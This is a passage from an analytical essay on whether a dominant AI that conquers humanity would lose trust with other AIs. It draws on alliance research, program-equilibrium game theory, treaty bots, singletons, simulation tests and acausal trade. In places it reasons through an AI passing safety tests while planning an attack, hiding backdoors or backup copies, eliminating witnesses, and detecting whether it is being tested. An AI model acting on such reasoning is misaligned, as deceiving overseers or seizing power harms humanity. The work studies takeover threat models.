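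Political scientists have measured more carefully how broken promises affect later alliances between states. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, used records of military alliances from 1816 to 2000 and found that a state with a reputation for keeping its agreements was significantly more likely to join later alliances. Such states also get better terms, according to research summarized on the foreign-policy website War on the Rocks. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a violation matters only as far as it separates reliable partners from unreliable ones, so observers give less weight to promises broken in hard times. In their appendix, Malta gets an unreliability score of 81 with one violation, while Germany gets 69 with two. They also note, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*,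 that states continue to ally with partners known to be unreliable. All of this work tests how states treat other states that they recognize as possible allies, so it cannot show whether a state loses allies by conquering people whom those allies would never have considered as partners.

The point about hard times carries over in part. A government that abandons an ally to save itself may still be a good partner in calmer years, but a dominant AI that broke a promise of peace to humans would have no such excuse, because it would have been under no pressure to attack them.

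Conquest could also hurt a conqueror that kept all its alliances. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that since the Second World War, states that broke security commitments have signaled a threatening lack of restraint. Other states responded by allying against them, building up their own weapons and withholding informal cooperation. The Melians predicted a similar response. Counterparts therefore have a reason to react to conquest even if they think the AI is honest, since an honest power can still be dangerous. But these states broke rules that their rivals had also signed, and a dominant AI and its counterparts might share no such rules.

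### Which onlookers changed their behavior

Other victims of the same conqueror reacted most directly. The tribes that allied in 1786 expected the same treatment from the same government, without needing a theory of its character. The reactions of Athens's subjects are harder to interpret, because fear and resentment had opposite effects on them, and they showed their resentment once they saw a chance to escape. An AI's later counterparts would resemble these victims only if they thought they were weak enough to be conquered next.

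The reputational argument depends mostly on how rival powers react, and the evidence is weakest for them. Greek rivals cited Athens' crimes for decades but chose their allies largely by who threatened them at the time. No source here shows a European power refusing an American offer because of what the United States did to the tribes. History therefore gives little support to the idea that equals will punish a conqueror for harming third parties, and somewhat more to the idea that they will arm against it or ask for better guarantees.

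An AI's counterparts could differ from all these onlookers, which could make the cost larger or smaller. Human rivals mostly distrusted one another already, so a conquest had little trust to destroy. European governments also shared a low view of the peoples they colonized, so one of them could rob a tribe without seeming likely to treat a European neighbor the same way. The Greeks had less of that reassurance about Melos because the victims were Greek, which may be why the charge lasted so long. Minds with alien goals might see humans as Europeans saw the tribes, or they might see the AI as just another stranger.

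Human governments also could not see one another's intentions directly. Spartans could not tell for certain whether an Athenian envoy meant to keep the peace, so they had to rely on past conduct, present interests and terms they could check, such as the demolition of a wall. If AIs can examine one another directly, reputation may matter even less among them than it did in these cases, where its role was modest.

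## How AIs might trust each other without relying on reputation

Premise 4 of the reputational argument fails if a conqueror can regain trust while giving up less than it would by leaving humans alone. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that AIs could inspect each other's minds, rebuild themselves to be visibly reliable, or jointly build another AI to act for both. They admit this may look like a lot of trouble but think it could be well worth it, because many more deals become possible once neither side can cheat.

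### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists have studied an idealized kind of mind-reading since the 1980s. Each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other's text before choosing a move. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without the programs, both would defect and get 1.

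Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they match exactly and defects if they don't. Two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with this property a *program equilibrium*. The players don't need to have met before or to meet again, and neither program refers to what its owner did before.

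He also proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in other games. The only limit is that each player must get at least as much as it could if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. These outcomes include both lopsided and fair bargains, so reading each other's programs can let players make a bargain binding but doesn't determine which bargain they reach.

Under exact matching, one extra space in a program's text is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle." A program could instead run its opponent's program to see what it does, but if each runs the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise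 it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the result. When two copies meet, the chain of runs within runs has a 5% chance of stopping at each step. It lasts 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation, which every earlier step then copies. But a program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's program 5% of the time.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proof instead. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as the rules of arithmetic it uses prove only true statements, nobody can exploit it.

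When two FairBots meet, they both cooperate. This outcome is hard to guess because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true," then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate."

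1. Suppose that the statement has a proof.
2. From that proof, each FairBot could derive a proof that the other cooperates.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true.
4. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the system can carry it out. It can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement.
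6. Both searches find a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and defects only when its search fails. This holds even if they were written in different programming languages. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

The proof assumes that each program receives the other's true text, that this text is what runs, and that nothing else affects the decision. Both programs also need enough computing power to find the proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two FairBots cooperate if the limit on the length of their proofs is high enough, and otherwise defect. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code "notably artificial" and answer "no, not yet"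 to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to run on proofs, and treat proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning about another mind.

Even if two AIs could do all this, it would not protect anyone who couldn't take part. Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, since it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. They compare this to having a cold, where nobody feels obliged to infect his friends to repay the virus for not making him sicker. They add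 that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behavior and respond to it.

Humans would be somewhere between a virus and another AI, because they could respond to what an AI did but couldn't read its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics but cheats customers who can't tell whether a car works. A mechanic who could check every car would have no reason to care how he treated other customers, though an observer who had only his sales record might not trust him.

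### What inspection could expose or miss

An AI that lets a counterpart inspect its mind reveals its goals, its abilities and any weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Suppose a deal would earn the AI 2, but inspection gives the counterpart a 5% chance of finding a flaw that lets it take everything the AI owns, worth 100. The expected loss of 5 exceeds the gain, so the AI should refuse. The danger is greatest if the counterpart is stronger, which the AI may not know. Surviving humans would be evidence that the AI can be trusted, and it could offer that evidence without being inspected.

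Programs that disclose information selectively could reduce this risk. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes programs that reveal private information depending on what program the other side has submitted. An AI could use one to keep its secrets from a counterpart that had not committed to honoring the deal. But each side would still have to show the other its program, and would have to trust that the program it was shown actually controlled the other's decisions.

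Inspection might also reveal too little. Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software, though he accepts that sharing them might have some value. Unlike FairBot, which takes only a few lines of code, a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to express "this system will keep its agreements" as a claim about them.

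Even ordinary programs have been hard for other programs to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing. Their analysis failed so badly that the top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played at random. An AI capable of defeating humanity would presumably be much better at analyzing code, but its counterpart might be equally good at hiding things in it.

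### Rewriting oneself to be reliable

An AI whose mind is too hard to read could build itself a simpler one. Suppose an opportunist has conquered humanity and then meets a counterpart that won't deal with it. It designs a new version of itself that keeps agreements, in a form the counterpart can check. It lets the counterpart watch the new version take over, and it deletes the old one. The record of the conquest is still accurate, but it describes an agent that no longer exists. The new version has to keep its deals with counterparts, but it doesn't have to care about humans or return their land.

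The opportunist gives up very little by rewriting itself to be honest. In the sale from earlier sections, a seller nobody trusts gets 1, an honest seller gets 3 and a cheat gets 5. No buyer who knew the AI's record would have given it the chance to get 5, so becoming honest raises its payoff from 1 to 3 on every sale. It also keeps everything it took from humans. All it loses through conquest is the resources it spends on the rewrite and any deals it misses in the meantime.

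But an AI that rewrites itself for gain might do so again. If a single prize were large enough, it would turn itself back into an opportunist, like the agent that saved up trust for one large betrayal. Unless the rewrite is hard to undo, the new version is therefore no more reliable than an opportunist protecting its reputation.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a young AI might sincerely promise humans something and still not bind the superintelligence it becomes, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four. Another AI making a deal with it would have the same worry, so it would need to inspect the rules by which the first AI can change as well as its present mind. The first AI might lock the part of itself that keeps agreements and leave the rest free to improve. But that part relies on the rest to decide what an agreement requires, so a change elsewhere could let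 the AI reinterpret a deal to escape it, even if the locked part stayed the same.

Even if an AI could perfectly lock itself into keeping a bargain, it could first hide a backup of its old self on a remote machine, with instructions to take back control once the counterpart had delivered its side. To rule this out, the counterpart would have to search everything the AI owns. That might be feasible for an AI confined to one planet but not for one spread over thousands of star systems.

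If an AI can rewrite itself, its past good conduct is also weaker evidence of how it will behave. An AI that spared humans might since have turned itself into an opportunist, so a careful counterpart would want to inspect it as well.

### A third AI that both sides build

Two AIs that can't verify each other might find it easier to verify something they build together. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scheme in which both AIs supervise the construction of a third, and each confirms that the new AI will carry out their agreement. They then hand power to it in small amounts until it is strong enough to carry the agreement out. Neither has to know what the other intends, because the third AI will keep to the agreement even if one of them would rather not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, except that the rulers can't design the child.

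A gradual handover limits what either side can lose if the other stops contributing, but it gives little protection against a hidden flaw. Assadi, who calls this kind of third AI a *treaty bot*, warns that one party could secretly build in a back door. That party would then have a strong reason to wait until more power had been transferred. If each side started with 100 units of power and has transferred 50, the third AI holds 100. A builder that could seize control of it would command 150 units against its partner's 50, even though every earlier transfer had gone smoothly.

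The partner is less likely to find the flaw if it is less skilled than the builder. Assadi points out that less sophisticated parties may be unable to design or inspect a treaty bot properly. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans almost certainly couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. A weaker AI dealing with a much stronger one might have the same problem.

How an AI conquered humanity would matter to a partner in such a project. If the AI passed human safety tests while planning its attack, or hid a flaw in a system that humans thought they controlled, it has already done to its makers what the partner fears. An AI that won by open force has given less evidence about whether it would sabotage a shared design.

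### What language models do when strategies are visible

Researchers have begun to test simple versions of these ideas with language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They asked models which of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. None of the programs was written to mislead the model, and programs that were would presumably be harder to judge.

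The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. Between stages, each model could see its opponent's last program and how the games had gone, then write a new program. The researchers told some models to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times. The deceivers tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. The programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first stage, then relied more on the history of play, even though the code was still available. The models, though, kept adapting to what their opponents had written.

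Glass designed a game in which players have no history to rely on. One player reads the other's strategy, written in ordinary English, and then decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Glass paired each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, making 81 pairings. The model Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each strategy required, and two other models agreed with 96.3% and 97.5% of its decisions. The strategies that scored best shared with some players and took from others, depending on those players' strategies. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took came last.

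One of the best performers, Chivalry, would be good for humans if AIs adopted it. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from anyone who would take from the harmless. With Glass's payoffs, losing one share from such a protector cancels the gain from robbing five harmless players. But in a simulation where successful strategies became more common, Chivalry survived from only about 20% of 2,000 random starting points. From the rest, both Chivalry and the strategy of always sharing nearly disappeared. Even Chivalry responds only to what a player would do now, so an AI that had destroyed humanity and then adopted a kinder strategy would pass its test.

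An AI might receive only a summary of another AI's mind. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the other player made decisions. They collected ten answers per model at each score. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma without a score, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. With a score of 100%, six always cooperated, whereas GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Two of the models responded to scores that were only random noise. An AI that reacted this way would be easy to fool with a false certificate of reliability.

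These experiments are still far from the theory. In the games with visible strategies, the rules guaranteed that the text a player saw would govern its opponent's play, but real counterparts would have to establish this for themselves. No model inspected another's neural network, so the models that wrote programs stayed opaque, and each could write a different program at the next stage. They also judged their opponents instead of proving things about them as FairBot does, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test the best model was wrong about one program in eight.

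### When a record of conquest would still matter

If inspection can be wrong, a counterpart should combine the inspection's result with its prior belief about the AI, which depends partly on the AI's history. In an earlier example, an observer put the chance that an AI was a promise-keeper at 4.5% after it conquered humans and at 79% after it spared them. The table shows what the observer would put that chance at if it also inspected the AI's mind and the AI passed, for inspections that are equally accurate for promise-keepers and opportunists.

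| Accuracy of the inspection | Belief if the AI conquered humans | Belief if it spared them |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 4.5% | 79% |
| 85% | 21% | 96% |
| 95% | 48% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.97% |

The buyer in the earlier sale needs to be more than one-third confident that the AI will keep the deal. Conquest still loses the AI that sale if the inspection is 85% accurate, but not if it is 95% accurate. If a betrayal would make the counterpart lose 1,000 times what it stands to gain, however, it needs to be more than 99.9% confident. Even with the best inspection in the table, a conqueror would then get no deal, while an AI that had spared humans would get one. As inspections improve, history therefore matters longest for deals in which one side could destroy the other. The figures assume that a conqueror is no better at fooling inspectors than other opportunists, which may be too generous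 if it won by deceiving humans.

If the counterpart could read the AI's mind completely, including how it might change, it would learn almost nothing more from the AI's record. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code, so the counterpart could still refuse to deal with any AI willing to rob the weak. But it would find the same willingness in an AI that had spared humans only to protect its reputation, and that AI would have given up the gains from conquest without getting any credit for it.

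An AI deciding whether to conquer humanity would have to guess, perhaps long before it meets any future counterparts, how well they will be able to inspect it. Suppose it is certain of everything else in the reputational argument but thinks there is a 90% chance that some substitute for reputation will work, so the probability p that all the premises about its lost deals hold is 10%. If those deals are worth five times what it gains from conquest, the expected loss is half the gain and it attacks, but if they are worth a thousand times as much as the gain, the expected loss is a hundred times the gain and it holds back.

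## Whether a lone victor has any audience left

A clean record or an inspected mind is useful to an AI only if someone remains to bargain with it. An AI strong enough to defeat humanity might also defeat its rivals on Earth in the same campaign, and then nobody on the planet could refuse its terms.

The usual name for this situation is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A victorious AI could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic. A moral code that told its followers to favor one another could also be one, if everyone eventually found it worthwhile to adopt.

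A singleton can also contain many agents with goals of their own. A lone victor might rule over thousands of lesser AIs that know what happened to humans, but they would have little power to punish it. When a state goes bad today, Bostrom writes, its people may emigrate, and other states may invade or overtake it. These checks disappear under a bad singleton, and so does the similar check of refusing to deal with a distrusted power. Assadi concedes that fear of setting a bad example cannot restrain an AI that needs nobody else.

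### Removing the witnesses

A dominant AI may be able to decide how many rivals survive, and so partly choose the size of its audience. Suppose human property is worth 5 to the AI, and rival AIs would respond to its seizure by withdrawing trade worth 8. Seizing it would then leave the AI 3 worse off. Suppose also that the rivals own things worth 20 to the AI, but defeating them would use up resources worth 16. Attacking only the rivals would gain the AI 20 but lose it 16 in the war and 8 in trade, a net loss of 4. Neither attack is worthwhile by itself, but attacking both would gain 25 and lose 24, a net gain of 1, because the AI would lose the trade only once.

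A reputational penalty can thus give an AI a reason to attack the agents that would impose it. In this example, humans are safe only if the rivals are hard to defeat. If the war cost 18 instead of 16, the AI would leave everyone alone. Rivals that understood this would have reason to treat preparations against humans as a threat to themselves, and to arm or unite before the AI attacked.

Rivals could also disappear by agreement. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good imagined that America and Russia would build the first two highly intelligent machines. He expected the machines to hold a summit conference and decide to merge. If machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. An AI's record might matter to a rival deciding whether to merge with it, but after the merger neither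 would need the other's trust.

### How likely a single winner is

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance that could help a single power take control and keep it forever. Cryptography could make centralized control harder. But the historical trend took thousands of years and mostly led to institutions with many members, so it is weak evidence that one AI will defeat all the others.

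Competition among today's AI developers also suggests that no single system will easily get far ahead of the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. But human researchers were still doing much of the work, and the pattern might not last once AIs do nearly all of it.

What happens then depends largely on r, the number of software doublings per doubling of research effort in the model that Assadi uses. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as much research per month, and with r at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. Suppose a leader's first doubling takes six months and an identical rival follows three months behind. When the leader finishes that doubling, its software is about 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's. When it finishes its eighth, about thirteen months later,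 its software is about 11 times as efficient, because the rival is still three months behind and software now improves much more in three months.

If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the leader is about a third ahead after its first doubling but only about 7% ahead after its third.

Assadi reports that r is usually below 1 in fields with reliable measurements, such as soybean yields, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He considers the computer chess estimate the most reliable of those for software, because it uses a continuous record of changes to a single program, and it is also the lowest. Both points fit his view that a sudden software explosion is unlikely.

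He also argues that AIs will join the human economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. They far surpass people at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, so they won't go straight from being too primitive to take part to being too advanced to need anyone. This is a good reason to expect a period of cooperation between AIs and humans, but a weaker reason to expect many AIs of similar strength at the end of it, since one AI could still outgrow the rest after they had all become competent at the tasks they used to fail.

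### Successors as an audience

A lone victor might create a new audience. If it builds more capable AIs or rebuilds itself, a successor could become stronger than the victor and want something different. That successor could then treat the victor as the victor treated humans. Hobbes similarly warned usurpers that their example would teach others how to take a throne.

According to the *precedent argument*, this is a reason for restraint. If an AI takes from humans because it can, whatever surpasses it will learn that the stronger take from the weaker. The AI should therefore treat weaker agents as it would want stronger ones to treat it.

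This rule, which some writers on AI credit to Good, does not appear in his 1962 essay, although the essay discusses machines that design their replacements and the danger of conflict between machines. Seneca gave the same advice to Roman slave owners in the first century, in a letter reminding them that they too could fall under a master's power.

A successor needs some reason to follow its predecessor's example of conquest. It might have learned from the predecessor's records, as language models learn from what people have written, since those records would include the conquest and whatever reasoning led to it. But a successor capable enough to surpass its builder could presumably work out without an example that the strong can rob the weak.

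A convention between generations would give it a better reason. Suppose each AI spares its maker, unless that maker destroyed its own. An AI that conquers humans then loses its claim to protection. Say it expects to own 100 by the time something surpasses it, and that there is a 20% chance that its successor will be outside its control. If human property is worth 1, it should spare humans as long as it sees more than a 5% chance that such a successor will follow the convention, since

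0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.

If human property is worth 30, even a successor certain to follow the convention would not be enough, because the protection is worth at most 20.

A convention of sparing one's makers would require less of an AI than a general duty to spare the weak. An AI that accepted the general duty might have to spare every insect, and people who farm pigs clearly don't follow that duty themselves. Under the convention, each generation would have to spare only the one that built it, so humans would qualify even if they weren't important for any other reason.

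But the successor will follow the convention for its own benefit only if it expects to be surpassed in turn. An AI that had reached the limits of technology would have no successor to fear. If every earlier AI could predict which generation would reach those limits, none would have a self-interested reason to follow the convention, by the same backward reasoning that undermines the chain store's threats. A custom in which each generation robs the last would also sustain itself, because an AI that expects to be robbed whatever it does gains nothing by sparing its predecessor.

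### When the builder chooses what comes next

The precedent argument also needs a reason why an AI would build something that might rob it. A builder can choose its successor's goals. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds another with the same goal, it has no reason to object when the new one dismantles it for parts, because the parts will become paperclips. The two do not need to bargain or judge each other by their records. The builder could even design a successor to protect it, regardless of how the builder had treated humans.

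AIs may find it as hard as humans do to control other AIs. Thompson summarizes a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would have to rely on other AIs to gather resources. If it might be unable to control them, it may decide not to try to seize everything. Thompson assumes that the AI in his own analysis is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

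Gans's argument gives the AI a reason to limit what it builds, but not to treat humans well. An AI that feared the assistants it might build could stay small, build none and still kill everyone on Earth. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might be similarly reluctant to design a much better one to replace it. He thought humans could get around this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. A machine that improved itself without changing its goals would have no successor to worry about.

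The precedent argument therefore applies to an AI that builds a stronger successor without being sure of the successor's goals. Competition could push an AI into taking that risk, but a lone victor has no competitors and could spend a thousand years learning to align its successors before building one.

By expanding into space, a lone victor could turn parts of itself into counterparts. A colony 100 light-years away would have to wait 200 years for an answer to a question, so the victor would have to let it make its own decisions. If 1,000 colonies each had an independent 1% chance of developing different goals, at least one almost certainly would. Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

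A colony that broke away from the conquering AI would learn almost nothing new about it from the fate of humans. The colony would be descended from the conqueror and might remember planning the attack. It would also know how the conqueror makes decisions, because it used to make them the same way. The conqueror's reputation would matter more to a successor built from scratch, which would have no such memories. The conqueror could leave humans out of the history it wrote for this successor, but it could not be sure that a more capable mind would never notice the gap.

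### Simulators who might be testing the AI

An AI that finds itself able to conquer humanity may wonder whether the opportunity is real. Its builders or a predecessor AI could have put it in a simulated world to see what it would do. A section of *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) discusses a self-improving AI testing its future versions for benevolence. If whoever runs the test uses the result to decide whether to release the AI or cooperate with it, the AI's reputation is at stake even though it sees no rivals.

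Turchin traces the idea of deliberately creating this doubt to Rolf Nelson, who made a public promise in 2007. If humans built a friendly AI, Nelson would have it simulate the hostile AI they might have built instead, and switch off the simulation if it destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI would be unable to tell whether it was the simulation, so it would have a reason not to destroy humanity.

Being switched off is not much of a threat to an AI that cares about the outside world. If it wants real paperclips, it loses nothing when a simulation ends, because simulated paperclips are worthless to it. The friendly AI would have to offer real paperclips as a reward. Suppose a hostile AI is ten times as likely to be built as a friendly one. Hostile AIs that followed a policy of mercy would gain overall only if the friendly AI gave them more than ten times the share of resources it asked them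 to give up. If it asked for half the reachable universe, it would have to give more than five times everything it owned. If it asked for a millionth, it would have to give a little more than one part in 100,000, which it could easily do. Running more simulations wouldn't change this for an AI that counts real paperclips, though it might for one that cares only about its own experiences.

Turchin asks for a share of about this size. He suggests that any advanced AI should spend a millionth of its resources on acting as a benevolent AI would. He calculates that this would be the energy of 100,000 stars for an AI that controlled a galaxy.

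The AI might be able to tell that it was not in a simulation, because the real world contains much more computing power than any simulation humans could run inside it. Some events are also hard to fake, such as a stock market's reaction to a superintelligent trader, which might require simulating many human minds. These clues are most useful for ruling out a simulation run by human testers, since simulators with a galaxy's worth of computers might reproduce all of them.

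A more serious problem is that nobody knows what the simulators would reward. They might favor an AI that is merciful, one that pursues its goals efficiently and without hesitation, or one with some trait that has nothing to do with humans. Suppose the AI sees a 2% chance of a reward worth 100 for sparing humans, and a 1.5% chance of an equal reward for destroying them. Sparing them is worth only 0.5 more in expectation, and if the two chances were equal, the simulators would give the AI no reason to prefer either choice.

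Turchin replies that the two choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. This asymmetry is a good reason for the AI to wait while it learns more, but it doesn't make a test of mercy any more likely than a test of ruthlessness, and a simulator that wanted decisiveness might count waiting as a failure. Waiting also gives humans time to build another AI.

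In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests why the odds might not be even. He argues that the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host" may already have established norms, and that there could be prudential as well as moral reasons to create a superintelligence that follows them. If simulators belonged to such a host, they might prefer AIs that could live peacefully with others. We would need a further assumption to conclude that their norms would protect an AI's makers.

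An AI would also have reason to distrust humans' arguments about simulators. Commenters on an earlier version, Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), objected that people who want to survive will argue against their own extermination whether or not the argument is true. Turchin answered that a motive can sometimes make an offer more believable. If he promises an AI ten paperclips for not killing him, his wish to live is evidence that he will deliver them. That seems right while the AI can still kill him. It is less clear why he would keep his promise once he was safe, and Nelson's promise would come due only after a friendly AI had made humans safe.

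Even if such appeals worked, they might not secure much. A reader of the open letter by Miller and colleagues worried that an AI preserving humanity only as a hedge would have no reason to give people lives worth living. A simulator testing for kindness would presumably check how people were living, but another might check only whether anyone had survived.

### Choices that match without contact

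An AI may also have a reason for restraint when no one is observing it. If two AIs reason in the same way about the same problem, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, even if they never meet.

In this version of the one-off prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the players are two such AIs on distant worlds, and neither can see or influence the other. The payoffs are still 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Three theories of rational choice treat this case differently.

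An agent that follows *causal decision theory* chooses the act with the best effects. Its choice can't affect what the distant AI does, and defecting brings it 2 more if the distant AI cooperates and 1 more if the distant AI defects. So the agent defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1.

An agent following *evidential decision theory* chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the two AIs make the same choice with probability m. Cooperating is worth 3m on average and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

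*Functional decision theory* tells an agent to choose as if it were setting its decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure runs. If the other AI runs the same procedure, both will cooperate or both will defect, so the agent cooperates and gets a payoff of 3.

Functional and evidential reasoners can disagree when two things are correlated because a third causes both. Suppose AIs in energy-rich regions are more likely to spare their makers, because they have more than enough energy, and also more likely to prosper. An evidential reasoner that didn't know how rich its region was might spare its makers because doing so would be evidence that the region is rich. A functional reasoner wouldn't spare them for that reason, because sparing them doesn't make the region any richer.

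This argument is not about reputation, because it doesn't assume that counterparts will find out about the conquest and draw conclusions from it. It would be just as strong if the AI destroyed every trace of humanity. It appears alongside the reputational argument because it might also lead a selfish AI to spare humans.

But it is unclear what the AI would gain. If its choice to spare humans means that similar AIs elsewhere spare their makers, this produces no extra paperclips. The correlation benefits the AI only if some other AI is making a similar decision about whether to spare it.

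Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes such a case. An AI called 9-tsiak, whose goal is to maximize a single variable, wakes more than two billion years ago. It concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that one even a few days older would have an overwhelming advantage. It therefore simulates the rival it most fears in a sealed part of its own mind and tries to negotiate its surrender. This kind of bargain, in which agents predict each other instead of communicating, is called an *acausal trade*. Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, April Fools' Day 2018) includes it among five ideas behind a speculation about God.

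9-tsiak is stronger than its makers and weaker than its imagined rival. An AI in that position might want every AI that reasons as it does to spare the weak. Suppose that robbing a weaker party brings in 5, and that being robbed costs 100. If w is the chance of being the weaker party, a shared policy of mercy is better when

100w > 5(1 − w),

so w needs to be only about 4.8%. A causal reasoner would ignore this calculation, because sparing its makers has no effect on what the older AI does. An evidential reasoner might be merciful because its own mercy would be good news about the older AI's. It might also reason the other way, if it thought that ruthless AIs were the ones that survived and took its own ruthlessness as a sign that it was one of them. Defenders of the argument expect functional reasoners to have the strongest motive for mercy, since they choose a policy for everyone who reasons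 alike.

### Why humans may be left out of the bargain

A functional reasoner cooperates with its twin because this gets it more of what it wants, not because it is friendly by nature. It would do even better under a narrower policy of sparing agents whose choices depend on its own and taking from everyone else. If the older AI followed that policy, it would spare 9-tsiak, and 9-tsiak could still rob its makers. Humans would be in the makers' position, because they would not be running the AI's decision procedure and their choices would not depend on its own.

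Critics compare them to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An AI that faces only the rock in the game above would defect, as PrudentBot does against programs that always cooperate. It might cooperate with the rock if many of its other opponents could predict its choice and would defect against anyone who exploited a rock. Suppose a share k of its opponents are rocks and the rest behave this way. It gets 5k + (1 − k) on average by exploiting the rocks and 3 by cooperating with everyone, so it cooperates only if fewer than half of its opponents are rocks.

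The critics add that the AI should weigh opponents by their wealth. If sparing humans means giving up half of the universe it could reach, the agents who object to conquest would have to offer deals worth more than that half, and the critics doubt that many agents would object at all. This is a strong argument against leaving humans half of everything. It is weaker if humans would keep only one planet, because deals with a few principled objectors might then be worth more than the AI would gain by taking it.

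Humans might join the bargain directly if their own choices depended on the AI's. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveler stranded in a desert. A driver who can read faces will take him to town only if the traveler will pay on arrival. Paying does the traveler no good once he is in town, so a causal reasoner would refuse to pay. The driver would foresee this and leave him in the desert. A functional reasoner would pay, so he would get the ride. Humans could likewise decline to switch on any AI unless it would spare them after it had become too strong to control.

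For this to work, humans would have to read the AI's intentions as well as the driver reads faces. If they guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping its word and switch it on anyway, an AI that will betray them gets its freedom just as easily as one that won't. Later, when the AI decides whether to keep its word, it can see that their decision didn't depend on what it would choose.

A small request would not necessarily solve this. By the critics' rough figure, a single star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach, so to refuse even that, the AI would have to be extremely confident that humans had failed to read it. That confidence takes only as much evidence as about 80 fair coin tosses would provide, and a superintelligence could study records of what its makers had checked and scans of their brains. Humans who could read an AI that well would have little need for the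 bargain, since they could probably use the same skill to build an AI that wanted to spare them anyway.

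## Other civilizations as a future audience

An AI that has defeated every rival on Earth still can't rule out civilizations elsewhere, and it can't destroy them before it finds them. Their possible existence gives it a reason to spare humans only if it might meet such a civilization and that civilization might learn what happened on Earth.

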